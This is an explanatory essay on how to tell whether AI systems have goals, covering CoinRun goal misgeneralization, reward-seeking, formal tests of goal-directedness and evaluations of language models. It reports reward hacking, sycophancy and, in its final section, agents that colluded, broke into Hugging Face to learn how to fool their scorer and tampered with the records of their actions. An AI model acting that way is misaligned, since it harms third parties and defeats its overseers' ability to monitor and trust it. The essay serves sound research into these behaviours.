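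Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) deliberately created a similar ambiguity in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was worth 10 points and was the only source of points. The levels varied during training, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers then moved the coin to random places, the agents still dealt competently with the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Researchers call this "goal misgeneralization", meaning that a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one its designers intended.

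Such an agent can still collect the coin by accident if the coin is on its way. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a similar agent, trained on 100,000 levels, got the randomly placed coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The trained agent did not seek out the coin and kept moving to the right once it was past the coin, so the small difference may be due to its greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

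An agent that always runs to the end might be trying to go right or trying to reach the wall. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall passable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and carried on through it every time. But the system's critic, the part that had learned to estimate how much reward was coming, gave the highest values to positions next to the wall, before the agent had gone through. Whether a coin was visible made no noticeable difference to these values. The part that chose the agent's moves therefore favoured moving right, while the critic favoured being at the wall, even though both had learned from the same games.

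In another experiment, agents learned to find a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. Every line that had earned them a reward was yellow, so their past rewards did not favour colour over shape. Their preference for colour presumably came from how such networks learn.

Training history singles out the coin in one respect: only the coin was worth points, so the agents would not have learned to run right if it had been worthless. On the historical reading of Wright's conditions, this makes getting the coin their goal, but that is hard to believe when they run straight past it. We could instead say that getting the coin is the *function* of running right and that the agents' goal is just to go right, much as Wright distinguished the function of the plankton's swimming from its goal. This description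 seems sensible, but it relies on what the agents did when the researchers moved the coin and opened the wall.

Changing an agent's training history can change what it pursues. When just 2 per cent of the training levels had randomly placed coins, agents were much more likely to pursue the coin. A separate paper, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), reports that agents trained with coins scattered over the rightmost fifth of the level did well with coins anywhere in it. In both cases, running straight to the end during training would sometimes have missed the coin. But varying the coin's position does not show whether an agent is looking for coins or for anything round and yellow. Training can separate two possible goals only if it includes situations where they require different actions.

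*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes making better use of rare situations of this kind. "Regret" is the difference between the best reward available in a level and the reward the agent gets. Suppose the coin is at the end in 99 levels out of 100. An agent that always runs to the end gets 99 per cent of the available reward, so a method that maximises average reward has little to correct. But the agent misses the coin in the remaining level, where its regret is as high as possible, so a method that minimises the worst regret has to change the agent's behaviour. The paper proves that approximately maximising average reward can leave an agent with the wrong goal, and that minimising the worst expected regret prevents this. In experiments with simple grid worlds, existing methods based on regret were more robust than the standard one, though they did not always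 find the ideal policy. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) continues work on the subject and cites research on associative learning in animals.

The CoinRun agents are also relevant to a common argument against artificial agency. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, argue that current systems lack genuine agency partly because they operate within "rigid boundaries of pre-programmed objectives". CoinRun's programmers wrote an objective of getting the coin, but the agents learned to do something else. They were not simply carrying out a programmed goal, though there may be other reasons to deny that they are agents.

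### Do trained systems pursue reward?

The AI researcher Alex Turner, whose view *Two notions of a goal* discusses, has argued that trained systems generally do not pursue reward, even though reward shaped them. Reward strengthens whatever in the network led to it. In the worked example, the reward determined how much the score changed and then played no further part. The network did not need to detect the reward or contain anything that represented it.

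If an agent gets a reward whenever it reaches the coin, training favours seeking the coin just as strongly as seeking reward. Evolution similarly favoured whatever led our ancestors to leave more descendants, but as Langosco and colleagues note, people tend to care more about things like food and love than about having as many descendants as possible.

We could test whether an agent pursues reward by offering it a choice between the coin without points and the points without the coin. An agent that pursued reward would take the points. An agent that runs past the coin in the ordinary game, where the coin is the only source of points, does not appear to be pursuing either.

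Some systems do choose actions for the reward they expect. Butlin describes one, R-Max, which learns what each action leads to and how much reward each state brings, then looks several steps ahead and picks the action that begins the most rewarding sequence. Turner's argument mainly concerns methods that adjust a policy directly, as in the worked example. So it gives us good reason to say that a trained system need not pursue reward, but not to say that no system does.

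Other behaviour can easily look like the pursuit of reward. Suppose a language model has to write a program that passes certain tests, and it cheats by writing the expected answers into the program. This earns a high reward in an unintended way, but the model's goal might have been to pass the tests or to look successful.

*Two notions of a goal* distinguishes a success metric from a target state. A success metric, such as reward, is used in training to evaluate what a system does. A target state is something the system acts to bring about. Butlin's account of goals seems to concern success metrics, since on his view an agent's actions succeed or fail according to how well they promote reward. He says he does not aim to distinguish goal-directed behaviour from habit. When a CoinRun agent runs past the coin to the end of the level, it fails by the metric used to train it but reaches its apparent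 target. Butlin and Turner therefore disagree less than they seem to.

### Language models and goals in prompts

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large collection of text. This works like supervised learning, except that nobody has to label the text, because the next word is the correct answer. Butlin concludes that a model with only this training is not an agent. When the model writes a reply, each word becomes part of the input for the next one. But during training its predictions did not affect its later inputs, so it could not have learned to choose one word for the sake of later ones.

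The people who wrote the text did choose their words for the effects they would have. A model trained on thousands of negotiations may open with a low offer because human buyers do, and they do it because it often works. The model is then in much the same position as the copied game player. Butlin would deny that it makes the offer in order to get a lower price. Dung is more willing to attribute goals at this stage, and suggests that we can best predict a sufficiently complex model of this kind by assuming that its goal is to predict text accurately.

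Developers often train such models further with rewards. InstructGPT, for example, began as the language model GPT-3 and was then trained by reinforcement on people's judgements of its replies. Whether this makes it an agent in Butlin's sense may depend on what counts as one output. If the output is a whole reply, and the next question is unrelated to it, the model resembles the slot-machine program. If each word is an output, earlier words affect the input for later ones, and training can favour an opening sentence because it makes a good ending possible. It is hard to say which way of counting is right. The case is clearer when a model learns by running a program, reading the result and trying again, because each attempt affects the model's next input.

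Rewards based on people's judgements can create the same ambiguity as the coin. *Agency from a causal perspective* describes a "sycophantic" model that adapts its answers to the user's political leanings. Its goal might be to please the user or to get more reward. If users gave higher ratings to answers they agreed with, pleasing answers would also have earned more reward, so nobody could tell from the training record which goal the model had acquired. A language model has also learned about reward and training from text before it receives any rewards, which makes it more plausible that training could strengthen a tendency to seek reward. Turner now accepts this point and considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022.

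A model can also get a new goal from a prompt, the text that someone gives it to respond to. Suppose one person asks a model to buy a bicycle for as little as possible, and another asks a copy of the same model to sell the bicycle for as much as possible. The two copies have the same weights and training history, but one tries to lower the price and the other to raise it. The difference between their goals therefore cannot come from their training.

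A defender of historical accounts can include the prompt in the history. Training gave the model a general tendency to follow instructions, and the prompt supplied a particular instruction. On Millikan's theory, the buyer's low offer could then have the derived function of getting a low price, even if no model had tried to buy that bicycle before. Wright's formula also allows for this, because it doesn't specify how a behaviour's tendency to produce a result must influence the behaviour. If the buyer's model makes a higher offer after learning that a low one would end the negotiations, this is some evidence that it makes offers because of what they are likely to achieve.

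Even the prompt and the training history together may not show what a system's goal is. Suppose the buyer's model accepts the seller's first price. It might have been trying to get a low price and bargained badly, or its training might have taught it to please whoever it is talking to. If the same model bargained skilfully with a seller who enjoyed haggling, a general lack of skill would no longer explain well why it accepted the first price.

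## Tests for goal-directedness in machine-learning systems, 2018 to 2026

Researchers can still study what a system does when its training record and prompt leave its goal uncertain. Since 2018 they have proposed several formal tests for goals, most inspired by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. He held that we are justified in saying a system has goals if treating it as having them predicts its behaviour well. Wright also required that the behaviour occur *because* it tends to bring the goal about.

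### Dennett's intentional stance

We can predict a falling stone's path from the laws of physics, which Dennett called taking the physical stance. With a chess computer, it is easier to ask what a player who wanted to win would do. Dennett called this the intentional stance, in which we treat something "as if it were a rational agent" with beliefs and desires. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) point out in *Agents and Devices* that if we said the stone wants to reach the ground, we would then have to explain why it follows a parabola and not some other path. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating if the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple descriptions.

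Treating a system as having a goal can predict its behaviour even when the behaviour doesn't occur because it tends to bring about that goal, as Wright requires. Suppose a machine replays White's moves from a recorded chess game that White won, and its opponent happens to repeat Black's. Treating the machine as wanting to win predicts its moves well, but the machine would have made the same moves if they had been losing ones. Dennett could reply that the prediction will fail once the opponent plays a different move. A test based on prediction therefore needs to cover more than the system's past behaviour.

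### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues turned the two stances into competing statistical models of the same behaviour. A "device" model is a rule that links what a system detects to what it does next. An "agent" model starts from a goal and works out which actions would serve it. The method initially gives each kind of model a probability of one half, then updates this in the light of the behaviour:

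P(agent) = *A*/(*A* + *D*)

Here *A* is the probability of the observed actions if the system is an agent, averaged over its possible goals. *D* is the probability of the same actions if the system is a device, averaged over the possible rules.

One test used a simple computer world where a triangle moved among walls and four coloured balloons. It compared two models of the triangle's behaviour. In the device model, each move depended only on the last move and on what was in front of the triangle. In the agent model, the triangle was trying to reach one of the balloons and could make mistakes on the way. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent model made its moves about 940 times as probable as the device model did, so the probability that it was an agent was about 0.999. When it ran in circles or turned at every wall, the device model made its moves far more probable.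 The triangle still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although 36 would have been enough, because that balloon was hard to reach by following a simple rule.

But the experimenter could make the triangle follow any sequence of moves. Like the jumping circle that infants watched, it could look like an agent without having a goal of its own.

The result also depends on which models the observer considers. When the triangle set off for one balloon and then went to another, it looked like an agent only if the agent model allowed for a change of goal. Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence and call the probability subjective. For Wright, whether a movement occurs because of what it leads to does not depend on the observer or their models.

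### If the action had a different effect

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that agents are systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. For example, a company that sets its prices to maximise profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. The paper argues that Orseau's method, which considers only what a system actually does, could mistake a rock for an agent if the rock were exactly the right size to block a pipe. Under the paper's definition, the rock is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

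Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so 25 per cent of the time it slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

and if it goes left, its chance is 0.3. Now suppose that the ice changes and the mouse slides the wrong way 75 per cent of the time. The two chances swap, so a mouse that is aware of the change and wants the cheese will go left. It should also go left if only the cheese moves, and right again if both the ice and the cheese change.

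This is very close to Wright's second condition. To test whether the rabbit runs because running leads to escape, we asked what it would do if running no longer helped, and Kenton and colleagues ask the same question about the mouse. They can also separate ends from means, which Wright's conditions do not. If the mouse's chance of getting cheese stopped depending on where it ended up, it would have no reason to respond to changes in the ice. This shows that it wants to reach the right-hand square only as a way of getting cheese.

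Whether a system passes the test can depend on whether we include the process that produced it. If someone replaces a heater with a cooler, the existing thermostat will still turn the cooler on when the room is cold, so the thermostat alone fails. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat and its design process together pass. Kenton and colleagues likewise count the training process in reinforcement learning as an agent, because training in a different environment would have produced a different policy. The trained policy generally does not count as one, because it stops adapting when training ends.

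A defender of Wright similarly included the engineers to account for the torpedo's turns, but this doesn't account for the missile assembled by accident. Butlin, by contrast, holds that a reinforcement learner remains an agent after its training stops. Both he and Kenton's group trace the trained system's apparent goals to its training, so they disagree partly about where to draw the agent's boundary.

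Including the learning process makes Kenton's test easier to pass. In outcome devaluation, experimenters withhold the food so that the rat cannot relearn, whereas Kenton's test allows a system to learn about the change through repeated trials. Even a rat that presses a lever purely out of habit will eventually stop if pressing no longer produces pellets, so it could pass Kenton's test without acting on any knowledge of what pressing achieves.

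Some trained systems can pass a test for goal-directedness without further training. For example, the bicycle-buying model raises its offer when given information that a low one would end the negotiations, and its weights do not change. This is better evidence about the model's own goal than a change in behaviour that appears only after retraining.

Kenton and colleagues also show how the training process can reveal a goal that the designers did not intend. Other researchers had suggested training a content recommender to maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user, so that it would have no incentive to influence the user's opinions. But engineers usually build such models from data on past users' behaviour. If people reacted differently to recommendations, the predictions would change, and training would produce a different recommender. On this interpretation, the recommender adapts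 to how it can influence people, and its influence is more than a side effect.

Applying the test requires a causal model of the situation, and the result depends on what the model includes. If a researcher leaves out the cheese, reaching the right-hand square looks like the mouse's final goal. The researcher must also label some features, such as the slipperiness of the ice, as "mechanisms" that determine how other things behave. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), MacDermott, Fox and colleagues object that the test classifies the same mouse as an agent in a model with these labels but not in an equivalent model without them.

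### A score for goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no answer with a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It measures how much better we can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a particular goal than by guessing at random. For a single choice among *n* options, the score is

MEG = max E[ln *q* − ln(1/*n*)]

Here *q* is the probability that a model of goal-directed behaviour assigns to the action the system takes, and E is the average over the system's actual behaviour. The models range from random choice to perfect pursuit of the goal, and "max" selects the most accurate one. "Maximum entropy" means that each model is as random as its level of success allows, which avoids building in other assumptions. If the system makes several choices, the quantity in brackets is summed over them.

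In the paper's example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The most accurate model predicts a move towards the cheese with probability 0.8. Its average score is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or about −0.50, compared with ln 0.5, or about −0.69, for a random guess. MEG is the difference, about 0.19. It would be 0 for a mouse that moved at random and about 0.69 for one that always went to the cheese.

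A mouse that *avoids* the cheese 80 per cent of the time also scores 0.19, because the range of models includes avoidance. MacDermott and colleagues mention that a minus sign could mark such cases, but leave it out for simplicity.

A system scores 0 for any goal that it cannot affect. This rule resembles Wright's first condition and has the same problem with the fish in the net, which would score 0 for the goal of getting free even though it is trying to escape.

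Success at an easy task is weaker evidence of a goal than success at a hard one. MacDermott and colleagues illustrated this with a grid where wind could blow the system over a cliff. An ideal policy for reaching a single square scored 37.8. The ideal policy's score fell to 16.8 with three target squares, then rose slightly to 18.9 with four. When the method instead searched for the goal that best predicted the behaviour, the scores stayed between about 32 and 35. The policy always headed for the nearest target squares, so a narrower goal predicted its movements better than the goal for which it was ideal. The goal that best predicts a system's behaviour can therefore differ from the one its reward specifies.

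MEG measures the behaviour of the finished system in the situations it normally meets, which makes it easy to mistake an accident for a goal. If the cheese is always on the right, a mechanical mouse that can only turn right gets the full 0.69, even though it is like the torpedo with a jammed rudder. Kenton's test would reveal this once someone moved the cheese. In CoinRun, MEG could not distinguish reaching the coin from reaching the end of the level as long as the two coincided. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that applying their measure after changes of the kind Kenton's group describes might solve this problem.

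A system's score also depends on which possible goals researchers consider. Any system that behaves without randomness gets the highest possible score for the "goal" of doing exactly what it does, so a language model's score for producing its own text would mean very little. If researchers leave out the goal a system really has, its score may be misleadingly low. MacDermott and colleagues therefore do not treat a low score as evidence that a system has no goal.

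### Do language models use their full ability?

A model that builds a poor tower from toy blocks may be bad at measuring them, or it may not have measured them carefully. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate these possibilities. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a goal it has been given. Their score is

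GD = (actual result − random result)/(possible result − random result)

The possible result is an estimate of what the model would achieve if it used its abilities fully, based on separate tests of each ability. If random choices give a tower of 15 cm on average, and the model could build one of 17 cm but builds one of 16.5 cm, it has achieved 1.5 cm of a possible 2 cm improvement over random choices, so its score is 0.75. A model with limited ability can still score 1 by doing as well as it can.

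The tests used a simulated set of three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. There were four tasks:

- Build the tallest possible tower from two blocks of unknown height. Each measurement had a typical error of 10 per cent, but the model could measure a block as often as it liked.
- Given the heights, say how to divide the blocks into two towers that are as equal as possible.
- Plan two equal towers and build them, although 20 per cent of the actions went wrong at random and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia sometimes appeared.
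- Do the same without knowing the heights in advance.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025 and found that most did not fully use their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one case, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and then started building without doing so.

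Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a full score. They did very well on the third task, although no model solved it perfectly. They fell somewhat short on the first and fourth tasks, which required measuring, and conversation length did not explain the shortfall. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and in a similar order when a tower collapsed and they could either rebuild it or give up.

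Everitt and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.0 Flash with messages telling it to "really go for it" or that its answer didn't matter. Encouragement improved its results on the measuring task, though not to its full ability, and discouragement made them worse. The discouraging message is a little like outcome devaluation, since it lowers the apparent value of success. But the model might have treated it as permission to be careless, in which case the worse results would reflect instruction-following rather than a weaker goal.

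A model with a low score may still have a goal. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short or finish quickly, which would conflict with careful measurement. Persistence is not always a sign of trying either, since some of the weaker models kept measuring because they were stuck repeating their own output. The method works best for measuring how strongly a model pursues a goal that researchers already know it has. Whether the model's actions occur because they serve that goal is a different question.

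The results are also dated, since none of the eight models is current. The study left out "thinking" models, which reason at length before acting, because they often invented replies from the simulated environment. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) instead changed an agent's surroundings in controlled ways. The agent coped well with changes that left a task equally difficult and with tasks that required pursuing one thing as a means to another. But harder tasks and irrelevant cues that looked like goals affected its behaviour. Its success with the altered tasks is some evidence that it was not just repeating a fixed routine, but its response to the cues suggests that its pursuit of the goal was easy to disrupt.

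### Looking for goals inside a network

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* also used probes to look for information about goals in the agent's internal activity before and after it reasoned. Probes are small models trained to predict some fact from the activity of a larger one. For example, if a probe can predict the position of an agent's target from this activity, the network contains information about that position.

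Okasha thought an inner representation was the best candidate for what goal-directed systems share, so finding one would be useful evidence. But a network can contain information that it does not use. For example, a probe trained only on the CoinRun agent's critic could have suggested that the agent was trying to reach the wall, although the agent ran straight through it.

Researchers could learn more by changing the agent's internal activity so that it indicated a target on the left instead of the right. If the agent then went left, the information would be helping to control its movement. This result would come closer than a successful probe to establishing the "because" that Wright's account requires. It would still not show whether the agent's goal was to reach the target or to do something that usually required going there.

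MacDermott and colleagues think that understanding how a network works internally could eventually help identify its goals more reliably than observing its behaviour, because the results might still hold in new situations. In 2024 they considered this kind of research to be in its infancy and behavioural tests to be more practical for the time being.

### Why did the agents attack Hugging Face?

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for AI developers. The agents were supposed to be working separately on exercises from ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, but had found a way to exchange messages. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the attack seemed "primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of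 the scorer", the program that marked the exercises, and not by stealing the answers. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

The agents' existing knowledge supports this conclusion. OpenAI had accidentally given many of them impossible exercises, and many were very confident that theirs could not be solved. Within hours of first communicating, they had a general way to produce the answers they needed to submit. But they believed the scorer would also read the record of their work and reject answers obtained improperly. Stolen answers would therefore have been of little use, but information about the scorer seemed valuable, and they hoped to find it in records of other ExploitGym runs at Hugging Face.

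The timing also fits, although less clearly. The attack grew out of a larger project to find ways to fool the scorer. Activity directed at Hugging Face fell sharply after the agents found nothing there that helped them fool the scorer. But many of the agents' runs had also ended by then, including the runs of all the central coordinators Wijk and colleagues identified. The fall would be much stronger evidence if the same agents had stayed active and turned to something else.

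The agents mistakenly believed that the scorer checked how they had obtained their answers. No such check existed, so fooling it was an impossible goal, like the alchemist's, and Woodfield's approach explains their pursuit of it better than Wright's original conditions do. Learning how the scorer worked was at least possible, but they wanted to learn this largely because of their mistaken belief.

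Much of the evidence for the motive comes from the agents' written reasoning, the text that a model produces before it acts. This text becomes part of the model's input, so it can influence what the model does next. The agents also do not seem to have written it to deceive the scorer. At least 20 per cent of the agents in the investigators' sample showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their actions, but they did not seem interested in disguising their reasoning. They managed to disguise some actions in about 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, though only on a small scale.

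Even honest reasoning may not give the real reason for an action, because, as Davidson pointed out, having a reason for an action is different from acting for that reason. A language model has learned from many examples of people explaining themselves, so it might write a plausible reason for something it would have done anyway. Researchers can test for this by editing the reasoning before the model acts. If an agent continued the attack after someone replaced its remarks about the scorer with a note that the scorer no longer mattered, those remarks were probably not the reason for its behaviour.

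The purpose of the attack as a whole may also differ from the purposes of the agents who joined it. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main period of the attack quickly took part. According to Wijk and colleagues, they joined because they thought the research into cheating would be broadly useful and because they tended to help their "peers". In the same way, someone may join a search party for a lost child mainly because their friends have joined.

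Some agents risked failing their own exercises to gather information for the others. This suggests that a high score for themselves was not their only goal, but the agents acting as recruiters looked for volunteers with little of their budget left, and told one that it had no score to lose. An agent that already considered its score lost could volunteer without putting the group first.

The agents' training history might help explain these tendencies, but Wijk and colleagues' investigation did not cover earlier incidents during training. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to ask, in cases like this, whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs that reinforced it. If earlier attempts to find out about a scorer had earned rewards, this would support the historical reading of Wright's second condition. But those rewards might also have strengthened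 a more general tendency to cheat, or to help other agents cheat.

An experiment in a sealed copy of the environment could distinguish between some of these possibilities. Researchers could give one group of agents an accurate description of the scorer, give a second group the official answers, and leave a third group unchanged. If only the first group stopped attacking Hugging Face, this would be strong evidence that the agents had attacked it to learn how the scorer worked.
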